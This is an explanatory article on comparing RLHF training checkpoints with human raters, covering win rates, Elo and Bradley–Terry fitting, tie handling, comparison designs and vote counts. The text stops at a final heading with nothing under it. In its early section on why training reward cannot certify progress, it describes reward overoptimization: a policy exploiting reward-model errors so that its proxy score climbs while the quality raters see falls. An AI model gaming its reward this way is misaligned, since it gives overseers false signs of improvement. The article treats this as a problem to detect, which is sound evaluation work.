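# Tracking alignment progress across training checkpoints with human evaluation

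## What is measured when checkpoints are compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers apply it to a model that can already write fluent text, to make its answers more useful and less harmful. Training makes many small updates to the model, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so developers can ask human raters whether the newest one or an older one gives better responses. The answer helps developers decide which checkpoint to release, when to stop training, and whether a change in the training recipe was worth making.

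### How preference training produces a series of checkpoints

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and later work has largely kept their procedure. They started with a model already trained on human-written summaries. Raters read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. A separate reward model then learned from these choices to give any summary a numerical score. The difference between two summaries' scores estimates the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Finally, the summarizing model, or policy, wrote summaries of many posts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to make high-scoring summaries more probable.

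People take part only in comparing responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the procedure to instructions of all sorts and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt. The policy then trained on about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels, and the reward model supplied every score.

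A single training run yields a series of checkpoints, and the developer may not keep the last one. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, scored the policy every five steps on prompts from outside the training set and released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

Developers produce a longer series when they repeat the whole cycle. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to raters and retraining on everything collected so far. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this roughly weekly for about five weeks. They trained a fresh reward model and a fresh policy each time, so the versions in their series are separately trained models rather than successive states of one model. They collected new comparisons on the latest policy because it writes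 high-scoring responses, and the reward model had seen too few of these. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, gives the related reason that models differ in their writing patterns, so results are more robust when the compared responses come from a model closely related to the one being trained.

### Why the training reward cannot certify progress

The average score from the reward model normally rises during a training run, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the training algorithm is designed to raise it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes the proxy reward, the score that training pushes up, from the gold reward, a more trusted score used to check it. The gold reward can come from human raters or from a model that stands in for them.

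Even harmless errors in the reward model make the proxy flattering. Suppose that the proxy score of a response equals its true quality plus an independent random error. Training favors responses with high scores, and some of those are high only because the error happened to be positive. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, as Gao and colleagues show, the expected gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by

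Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With errors that vary as much as quality does, half of the climb is real.

In this mild case the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does. The outcome can be worse because the policy moves away from the responses that raters compared. Stiennon and colleagues point out that their reward model had limited capacity and had seen only a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Outside that range its errors need not be random, and reinforcement learning is effective at finding them because the policy earns a higher score for any response the reward model overrates, even though raters would not consider it better. Researchers call it overoptimization when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the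 adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Current developers still face this problem. Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that under its first training recipe, the policy's standing in in-house comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. An AI judge calibrated to human labels made those comparisons. Reflection holds that only fresh human labels on the trained policy's own outputs can reliably detect such a divergence, and it collects them every two weeks on the latest checkpoints. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule that developers should never evaluate an RLHF system only with the reward model that trained it.

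### Three readings of one run

A hypothetical example shows what human judgments add. A developer saves four checkpoints, A to D, at equal intervals during one training run, and raters cast enough votes that chance doesn't affect the results.

| Model | Proxy reward | Win rate against starting model | Elo rating | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | – | 1000 | 0 |
| A | 0.45 | 58% | 1056 | 0.32 |
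| B | 0.90 | 66% | 1115 | 0.66 |
| C | 1.35 | 69% | 1139 | 0.80 |
| D | 1.80 | 63% | 1092 | 0.53 |

On the proxy reward alone the developer would release D. Raters prefer C.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a checkpoint's response to that of a fixed baseline, here the starting model. A common baseline lets a developer rank models that were never compared directly. Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written summaries in their dataset as the baseline. Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. The baseline needs to be moderately strong, because if it nearly always loses, the win rate has almost no room to rise at later checkpoints. Ouyang and colleagues chose their largest supervised model because its performance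 was near the middle of the models they compared.

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. Raters also compare B with C, C with D and so on, and a statistical fit gives each model a score so that the difference between two scores predicts the win rate. C's 47-point lead over D corresponds to raters choosing C about 57% of the time. Only differences are meaningful, so the zero point is set by convention. Bai and colleagues measured from the initial snapshot of the run, while Reflection assigned 1,000 points to an outside model, GLM 5.2.

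The gold reward in the last column is the raters' votes converted to the reward model's scale, where one unit is worth about 174 Elo points by Bai and colleagues' conversion. The reward model's own score, the proxy, implies that raters will prefer D to the starting model about 86% of the time, but they prefer it 63% of the time. Between C and D, the proxy rises by 0.45 while the gold reward falls by 0.27. Drawing such a curve from human votes requires a large number of them, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters and trained smaller proxies on its choices.

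### KL distance

Plots of proxy and gold reward often have KL (Kullback–Leibler) distance on the horizontal axis instead of training steps. KL distance measures how far a checkpoint's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, a developer samples responses from the checkpoint, divides each response's probability under the checkpoint by its probability under the starting model, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats, and identical models have a distance of zero. A distance of 2 nats means that the checkpoint gives its own responses about seven times the probability that the starting model gives them, on a geometric average.

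The effect of a training step depends on the learning rate and other settings, so step 300 of one run may be much further from the starting model than step 300 of another. KL distance puts both runs on the same scale. Gao and colleagues found that it rises steadily during reinforcement learning, roughly with the square of the number of steps when training doesn't restrain the policy. Checkpoints A to D might then be 2, 8, 18 and 32 nats from the starting model. The same study varied the strength of the restraint and found that the gold reward depended on the distance reached, not on how strong the restraint was. Many plots use the square root of the distance because Bai and colleagues found that the reward grows almost linearly with it for much of training.

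The restraint itself is a penalty on KL distance. In Stiennon and colleagues' version the policy receives, for a response y to a prompt x,

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. The second term discourages the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering. It also keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model trained, and for this reason a large KL distance is a warning that the reward model may be scoring text it has little basis to judge.

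Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, does not train the policy, yet it has a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance for a similar gain, and a policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL distance to compare different methods of optimization.

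### What can be held out

A fair comparison changes only the checkpoint. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 tasks with the same system prompt and scoring protocol. AI judges did the scoring, which makes it easy to keep conditions constant. This is harder with human evaluation because raters and their standards can change between batches.

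Developers make a test independent of training by holding material out of training, because using the same test at every checkpoint is not enough. The material they hold out determines which errors they can detect.

Testing on held-out prompts guards against a policy that has only adapted to its training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer because prompts from the same customer tend to be similar. They also noted that people had written these prompts for InstructGPT models, which probably put the older GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The split could not remove this bias, so they ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Held-out prompts also don't correct a faulty scorer. The regular checks in *Rufus-Air* used prompts from outside training, but the score still came from a reward model.

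Held-out comparison data can provide a separate scorer. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, using the first model to train policies and the second to grade them. The second model will not usually share errors specific to the first half's sample of votes, but it will share errors common to both halves, so they call these experiments inconclusive. In their view, the rigorous test is to have raters compare snapshots from different points in the run, though this is slow and expensive.

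Held-out raters can show whether a policy has learned the tastes of one small team. To check this for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group from the same vendors, who produced no training data and took no screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training raters did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) among the training raters. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups.

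The small drop is good evidence that the models had not just fitted individual tastes. It is weaker evidence about people unlike the contractors, since both groups came through the same vendors. The comparison with GPT-3 was also lopsided, with training raters preferring the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. Two groups can agree on a gap that large and still disagree about neighboring checkpoints.

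### Two formats of comparison

In the more common format, raters judge single responses to fixed prompts. Reflection's raters work through 200 to 300 prompts per batch, comparing a checkpoint's response with one from an anchor model. Five people label each pair, and the final label is the mean of the three labels that agree most. This makes the result more stable but hides some real disagreement. Every checkpoint gets the same prompts, so a developer can store old responses and reuse them. The weakness is that raters did not write the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a rater infers may differ from what the user wanted.

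Bai and colleagues had raters hold live conversations with two models at once. Raters typed a message, saw one response from each model, chose the better one, and continued the conversation from there. Because raters write the messages themselves, they know what they meant to ask, and the test can reveal behavior that appears only after several turns. However, no two conversations are alike, and both models must be running at the same time. Lambert also cautions that people who judge answers to their own questions may reward a model for agreeing with them.

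### What "better" means

In either format, C's win rate of 69% means that these raters, under these instructions, chose its responses over the starting model's 69 times in 100. As Lambert notes, the preferred response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the responses may be wrong.

Developers differ in how much they define quality for their raters. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely, and the raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues largely let raters decide for themselves what counts as helpful or harmful, and agreement with researchers was about 63%. The standard can also change with the models being tested. When checkpoints were weak, Reflection's raters gave most weight to how fully a response covered the request. As checkpoints improved, they gave more weight to whether the response stayed focused.

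Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The published win rates are therefore based on a different definition of a good response from the one the reward model learned.

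## How votes become win rates and Elo ratings

A win rate describes one pair of models. A starting model and four checkpoints make ten pairs, and raters may have voted on only some of them. Elo ratings predict a win rate for every pair, including pairs with no votes. These predictions are reliable only if the votes follow a simple pattern, and they depend on how the developer treats ties and chooses which pairs to compare.

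### From strengths to points

The pattern is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo published in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. It gives each checkpoint a positive strength s, and raters prefer X to Y with probability

P(X beats Y) = s_X / (s_X + s_Y).

A checkpoint three times as strong as another wins 75% of the time. Taking logarithms, θ = log s, turns the ratio into a difference:

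P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_X − θ_Y)).

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function, and it makes the log odds of a win equal to the difference between the two scores. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, use the same curve in different units:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the model's own rating minus its opponent's. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. To go the other way, D is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of wins divided by losses, so 60 wins in 100 give 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points.

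Papers often get the sign in the exponent wrong. Bai and colleagues omit the minus sign in their equation 2.1, which would give the higher-rated model the lower win rate unless D meant the opponent's rating minus the model's own. The likelihood formula in their appendix has the correct signs, so the error seems confined to the printed conversion. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, also reverses the sign in its conversion formula.

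Reward models use the same curve with natural logarithms, so one unit of reward-model score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) give this formula in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. A one-unit lead predicts a win rate of 73%.

### Fitting all the checkpoints together

Suppose X wins N_X comparisons against Y and loses N_Y. Bai and colleagues write the log-likelihood of that result, the logarithm of its probability under given ratings, as

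log P = −N_X log(1 + e^(θ_Y − θ_X)) − N_Y log(1 + e^(θ_X − θ_Y)).

The maximum-likelihood ratings are those that make the observed votes most probable. With two checkpoints, they reproduce the observed win rate. With more, the developer adds up the log-likelihood of the votes for every pair and finds the ratings that maximize the total. Under these ratings, each checkpoint's expected number of wins across all its opponents equals the number it actually won. Because the ratings are fitted together, votes between X and Z and between Z and Y also help determine the gap between X and Y.

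The computation is short. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals, starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each one by

s_X = w_X / Σ [n_XY / (s_X + s_Y)],

where w_X is X's total number of wins, n_XY is the number of comparisons between X and Y, and the sum runs over all of X's opponents. The same study repeats this until no strength changes by more than one part in 100 million. *SciArena* (2025), a platform on which researchers compare answers about scientific literature, obtains its ratings by logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data with +1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for the rest.

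The fit also gives a standard error for each rating, which is small when the likelihood falls steeply as the rating moves away from its best value. If a checkpoint wins 60 of 100 comparisons against another, its estimated lead is about 70 points, with a standard error of about 35. If a checkpoint wins every comparison, its best-fitting rating is infinite. A small penalty on large scores keeps the rating finite, and *OSCAR* (2026) applies one to 1,689 human votes on six models.

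### Updating game by game

Chess organizations adjust ratings after every game instead. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the rule as

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win probability that the current ratings predict, and K sets the size of each adjustment. Recent games count for more, which suits players who improve or decline. A checkpoint doesn't change once the developer has saved it, so the order of the votes carries no information about its quality, but it still affects the result.

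When Elo ratings are updated after each vote, the order of the votes can change the gap between two models by hundreds of points. For example, X and Y both start at 1,000 points, K is 32, and X wins 60 of 100 comparisons. If the 60 wins all come first, X finishes about 400 points behind Y. If the 40 losses come first, X finishes about 500 points ahead. Maximum likelihood gives X a 70-point lead in both cases.

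Boubdir and colleagues tested less extreme orders by simulating 1,000 votes and shuffling them. Ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. When the win rate was near 50%, as it often is between neighboring checkpoints, a single ordering could rank the worse model higher, and a larger K made this problem worse. They recommend averaging ratings over at least 100 shuffles, which removes the effect of order but not the chance variation in the votes.

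A very small K can also produce the wrong ranking. In one of their simulations, the first model beat the second 51% of the time and the second beat the third 75% of the time. With K = 1, even the average of 100 shuffles ranked the second model above the first. The gap between the second and third was 142 points, but a 75% win rate implies a gap of 191, so the ratings had evidently not settled.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, originally updated its Elo ratings game by game and averaged them over 1,000 shuffles of the votes to make them more stable. LMSYS, which ran the site, explains in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it switched to a Bradley–Terry fit because it had the full record of votes and most of the models were static. The ratings hardly changed, but the error estimates improved because the old ones had included variation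 caused only by the order of the votes. *am-ELO* (2025) made the same switch for the same reason. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for humor writing, still calculates game-by-game Elo, averaged over ten shuffles, but only as a secondary check on its Bradley–Terry ratings.

### When one scale does not fit

If X beats Y 75% of the time, its odds of winning are 3 to 1. If Y also beats Z 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds and predicts that X will beat Z at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. In Elo points, X is rated 191 above Y and 382 above Z.

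Suppose raters then compare X with Z directly and prefer X only 82% of the time, with enough votes to rule out chance. That win rate corresponds to 263 points. The order is not in doubt, since X beats both of the others and Y beats Z, but no set of three ratings can reproduce all three results. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit puts Z at 0, Y at 157 and X at 313, and gets every win rate wrong:

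| Pair | Observed win rate | Win rate from fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 75% | 71% |
| Y against Z | 75% | 71% |
| X against Z | 82% | 86% |

Bai and colleagues expected shortfalls of this kind, because a rating reduces pairwise results to a single scale. One possible cause is that all three checkpoints answer equally well on a third of the prompts, where raters choose at random. On the others, X beats Y and Y beats Z at odds of 7 to 1, so X beats Z at 49 to 1. This would produce exactly the overall win rates seen here, 75%, 75% and 82%. A single scale would hide X's much larger lead on the prompts where the checkpoints differ, but separate ratings for different kinds of prompt might reveal it.

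A poor fit can also reverse the order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players, of whom the first narrowly beats both of the others and the second easily beats the third. If these win rates are 55% and 95%, and each pair gets 100 votes, the first player collects 110 wins and the second 140. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ratings rank players by total wins, so the second player gets the highest rating despite losing to the first. A developer choosing between two leading checkpoints should therefore look at their direct comparison as well as their ratings.

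No rating can represent a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing such preferences onto one scale can destabilize or distort rankings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that Elo's prediction errors can also grow quickly when similar agents join the pool. Checkpoints saved close together are likely to be similar, and each adds its own votes, so the fit gives more weight to results involving that type of model.

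When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold exactly, extra votes on one pair pull the ratings toward that pair's result as well as making them more precise. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) counters this pull by weighting each vote inversely to the probability that the site would show that pair. It also uses standard errors that remain valid in large samples when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

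### The zero point and shared opponents

Because only differences between ratings matter, maximum likelihood has no unique solution until the developer fixes one value. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero, while Ameli and colleagues require the scores to average zero. For a training run, setting the starting model's rating to zero is convenient because each later rating then shows the progress since the start. The starting model's rating has no error, and the error on any other checkpoint's rating is the error in its lead over the starting model.

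Kundu and colleagues used two rating scales with different zero points in the same paper, so a rating of 100 means something different on each. Ratings based on human votes were set relative to the initial snapshot, which had already received some training on human feedback, while ratings calculated by a reward model were set relative to the fixed reply "I can't help you with that."

This is also why ratings from separate studies cannot be combined if the studies have no model in common. Adding 500 points to every rating in one study would not contradict any vote. A shared model fixes the offset between the studies, as long as it behaves the same way in both and the raters apply the same standard. Bai and colleagues found smaller gaps between their starting models than an earlier study had found between equivalent ones. They attributed this mainly to a change in how they sampled responses,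 but thought that different raters, or raters who had become used to better models, might also have contributed.

Even within one pool of votes, two versions may have too few opponents in common for a reliable comparison. LMSYS rated the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152. It had retired the March version when the June version arrived, so the March version had never faced the models added later, and the site's visitors might have changed too. LMSYS could not tell whether these changes or a real decline caused the gap. It put the March version back online to collect new votes, some in direct comparisons with the June version.

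### What to do with ties

Raters often cannot choose, and the Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie. Suppose that in 100 comparisons X wins 45, loses 25 and ties 30. The rating gap depends on what the developer does with the 30:

| Treatment of ties | X's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 102 |
| Count each as half a win and half a loss | 70 |
| Rao–Kupper model | 78 |
| Davidson model | 102 |

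The last two treat a tie as a third outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model, raters declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. X wins with probability s_X / (s_X + νs_Y), where ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. Davidson's model makes the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie proportional to s_X, s_Y and ν√(s_X s_Y). The ratio of wins to losses is still s_X / s_Y, so for a single pair the gap is the same as when the developer discards the ties.

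Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the rater was unsure, both in training and in evaluation, so their ratings describe only the cases in which raters had a preference. This can greatly exaggerate the difference between neighboring checkpoints. If checkpoint X wins 8 comparisons, loses 2 and ties 90, discarding the ties gives it a win rate of 80% and a lead of 241 Elo points. Counting the ties as half-wins gives 53% and 21 points. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. If a developer also reports the share of ties, readers can see which one matters.

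LMSYS and *OSCAR* count a tie as half a win for each model. This assumes that a tie is evidence of equal ability, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Ties made up 30–40% of the votes in their three datasets from Chatbot Arena. When they ignored ties in updating the ratings, accuracy at predicting later votes, ties included, rose by 0.5–3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Removing the same number of votes at random did not help. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts, as rated by GPT-4.1, but the gap between two models' ratings had little effect on how often they tied. The small effect of the rating gap also counts against the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, in which closely matched models tie more often.

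Ameli and colleagues found a similar weakness in about 1.4 million Arena comparisons, 20% of which were ties. Both classical models fit the ties with errors of more than 10%, and the fit improved greatly when the tendency to tie could vary from pair to pair. The rankings from the different models still agreed closely, especially at the top, so the choice of statistical model affects how far apart checkpoints seem more than it affects their order.

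A tie also doesn't show whether both responses were good. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. If two checkpoints both improve enough that raters choose "tie" where they used to choose "both are bad", counting either vote as half a win for each checkpoint shows no change between them.

### Which pairs to compare

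A developer with a fixed number of votes to spend on a starting model and checkpoints A to D can compare every checkpoint with the starting model, compare each model with the next, or compare all pairs. If win rates are near 50% and each design divides the votes evenly among its pairs, the relative standard errors are:

| Design | Pairs | Error, D against start | Error, D against C |
|---|---|---|---|
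| Every checkpoint against start | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Neighbors only | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| All pairs | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing every checkpoint with a common baseline works well for measuring how far training has come. Comparing neighboring checkpoints is better for deciding whether the latest checkpoint improved on the previous one, but errors accumulate when these comparisons are chained to measure overall progress. Comparing all pairs does as well as the better of these two designs on each question, because indirect comparisons make up for each pair getting fewer votes.

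Comparing all pairs also lets a developer check whether a single rating scale fits the votes, which the other two designs do not. With four pairs and five models, some set of ratings will reproduce any four win rates exactly, so it is impossible to tell from the votes that a single scale is wrong. In the earlier example, a developer who skipped the comparison between X and Z would have reported 90% instead of 82%. Boubdir and colleagues therefore advise caution in interpreting Elo scores when some pairs have no votes.

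The drawback is that every new checkpoint must be compared with all the earlier ones, and many of those comparisons will be lopsided and uninformative. Chatbot Arena directs more votes to pairs of similar models, where the outcome is less certain. For a training run, a reasonable compromise is to compare each checkpoint with both its predecessor and the starting model. Five models, including the starting model, then require seven pairs, and the developer can check whether the rating differences add up among the starting model and any two consecutive checkpoints.

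Whatever the design, a win rate against a weak baseline eventually runs out of room to rise. The logistic curve shows how soon:

| Lead over baseline | Win rate | Rise in win rate from 100 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14 percentage points |
| 200 | 76% | 9 |
| 400 | 91% | 4 |
| 600 | 97% | 1.3 |

Two checkpoints that lead the baseline by 600 and 700 Elo points differ by only about 13 wins in 1,000 against it, but the better one wins 64% of direct comparisons between them. Careless votes make large leads even harder to measure. If raters choose at random in 4% of comparisons, no checkpoint can win more than 98% of the time, and a true lead of 700 points looks like about 570. A developer can avoid this by switching to a stronger baseline partway through the run, as long as raters also compare the old and new baselines to keep earlier and later ratings on the same scale.

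## How many comparisons it takes to tell two checkpoints apart

Developers usually collect a few hundred votes on a pair of checkpoints, few enough that chance alone can move the win rate by several percentage points. Smaller real differences between checkpoints take more votes to detect. More votes are also needed when raters make mistakes, or when the same person votes repeatedly or the same prompt is used repeatedly.

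### The margin of error on a win rate

Suppose raters prefer checkpoint X in a share p of n independent comparisons. The standard error of this win rate, the typical size of its chance error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured win rate to 1.96 above it, and about 95 in 100 such intervals contain the true win rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error next to every score. The advice is about automatic tests, but the formulas work equally well for votes.

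If checkpoint X wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 50% to 70%. That corresponds to a lead of between 3 and 144 Elo points. The checkpoints could be almost equal, or X could lead by twice the 70 points that correspond to a 60% win rate. Four times as many comparisons would halve the width of the interval, so 240 wins in 400 would give about 55% to 65%.

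### How many votes a given difference needs

A developer can calculate the number of votes before collecting any. The usual targets are a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the checkpoints are equal, and a power of 80%, meaning that the test detects a real difference four times in five. If X's true win rate is p, this takes

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

votes, or roughly 2 divided by the square of the lead over 50%.

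| True win rate | Elo lead | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 |
| 55% | 35 | 783 |
| 52% | 14 | about 4,900 |

Software can do this calculation. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, has a similar formula for the difference between two accuracies. It uses simulation instead when the two models tend to fail on the same items.

These figures assume that raters compare the two checkpoints directly. In the hypothetical run with checkpoints A to D, detecting C's 47-point lead over D takes about 430 direct votes. If raters compare C and D only with the starting model, each win rate has its own chance error, and the developer needs about 980 votes per checkpoint, or nearly 2,000 in all.

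Using the same prompts and the same baseline responses for both checkpoints recovers some of this loss. A prompt on which the baseline does badly helps both, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and that shared variation cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

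Collecting too few votes also makes the differences that are detected look too large. Suppose X's true win rate is 55% and the developer collects 100 votes. The test will detect the difference less than one time in five, and only when X wins about 60 comparisons or more. Any significant lead the developer finds for X will therefore be at least twice the true lead.

Many published human checks are this small or smaller. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used three non-expert raters to judge 150 pairs of responses, and acknowledges that the check lacks statistical power. With 150 independent votes, a test reaches 80% power only if the true win rate is at least about 61%. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested an image-generation method with 30 prompts and one rater, which needs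 a true win rate of about 75% for the same power. Both papers rely mainly on automatic scores, and both compare training methods, which may differ by more than neighboring checkpoints do. Reflection's regular batches of 200 to 300 prompts can detect win rates of about 58% to 60%, or slightly lower because five people label each pair.

### What rater disagreement costs

Raters sometimes pick the response that they would reject after a closer look. If this happens at random in a share e of comparisons, a true win rate of p appears as

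0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

When raters get a quarter of the comparisons wrong, a true 60% looks like 55%, and the votes needed rise from 194 to 783.

A developer can't observe e directly but can measure how often two people choose the same response. If two people make independent errors at the same rate, they agree in a share a = (1 − e)² + e² of comparisons, so errors multiply the number of votes needed by about 1/(2a − 1).

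| Agreement rate | Implied error rate | Votes needed, relative to error-free raters |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 8% | 1.4 times |
| 77% | 13% | 1.9 times |
| 73% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| 63% | 25% | 3.8 times |

Measured agreement covers this whole range. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, the researchers who designed the task agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4), no more often than the raters agreed with them (77%, ±2). Better raters would therefore not have removed most of the disagreement. Agreement varied from about 65% to 85%, depending on the rater and the difficulty of the comparison. In Bai and colleagues' project, agreement was 63%, so under the simple error model each vote contained about half as much information as a vote from Stiennon's raters.

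Meta measured rater agreement for its Llama 2 models with a different statistic, Gwet's AC2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports values between 0.37 and 0.55, with the lower values coming from pairs of models that had similar win rates. AC2 is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, and it gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale. If raters simply chose between two responses that won equally often, AC2 would equal 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the agreement rate, so these values would correspond to agreement rates of about 69% and 78%. The raters used a seven-point scale, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

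Some disagreement is a matter of taste. If 55% of people prefer X's detailed answers and 45% prefer Y's short ones, nobody has made a mistake and 55% is the correct result. The developer needs 783 votes whether the disagreement comes from taste or error, because the number depends on the win rate raters produce. Clearer instructions can reduce that number only if the disagreement comes from error.

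### Why later checkpoints are harder to separate

Progress tends to slow during a run, so later checkpoints usually take more votes to tell apart. In the hypothetical example, detecting A's 56-point Elo lead over the starting model takes about 300 votes, while detecting C's 24-point lead over B takes about 1,650.

Votes may also become less consistent as both responses get better. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in three stages: first on their initial models, then on responses that an early reward model had selected by best-of-n sampling, and finally on policies from their weekly training cycle. Their reward models predicted raters' choices with 74% accuracy on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. If noisier votes caused the whole decline, detecting the same true difference would take about twice as many votes in the third set as in the first. But the reward models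 were also trained on fewer of the later responses, which may explain part of the decline.

A developer can reduce the number of votes needed by comparing checkpoints that are further apart. If each of two successive checkpoints gains 2 percentage points on the one before, the last leads the first by about 4 points, and detecting that lead takes a quarter of the votes needed to detect a 2-point lead. The result shows whether training is still making progress, but not which of the two steps helped.

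### Votes that are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each vote is a separate piece of evidence. Votes on the same prompt tend to agree because some prompts suit one checkpoint better than the other. Votes from the same rater also resemble one another: a rater who likes long answers will keep choosing the checkpoint that writes them. If votes come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two votes in the same group, n votes contain as much information as

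n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent votes.

If the chance that a rater prefers X varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, the correlation between two votes on the same prompt is 1/3. When five people vote on each of 80 prompts, their 400 votes are then equivalent to 171 independent ones. Correlation between votes from the same rater can reduce the equivalent number of independent votes more, because each rater casts more votes than each prompt receives. If eight raters cast 50 votes each, a correlation of 0.05 makes the 400 votes equivalent to 116 independent ones.

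In automatic tests, Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. Because the effect varies this much, a developer has to estimate the correlation from the votes, which requires recording who cast each vote and on which prompt.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when an analysis ignores who gave each rating. They drew repeated samples from existing sets of human ratings and compared a simulated good model with a slightly worse one. In one set, the same people had rated batches of 20 social media comments for toxicity. When the samples kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures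 and at least doubled on the rest. The exact multiples may not carry over to preferences between two responses, but most preference data also comes from people who each judge many items.

Live conversations, such as those in Bai and colleagues' tests, have both problems because one rater casts several votes on one topic. The simplest remedy is to average the votes within each conversation or rater and calculate the standard error from those averages. A developer can also resample whole raters and whole prompts many times and measure how much the win rate varies.

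How to group the votes depends on whom the claim is about. If the developer only wants to know what the current team of raters thinks of a new checkpoint, the votes need grouping only by prompt, because the team is not standing in for a larger population. If the claim is about users in general, the votes must also be grouped by rater, because eight raters are a sample of eight people, however many votes they cast.

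### More prompts or more raters per prompt

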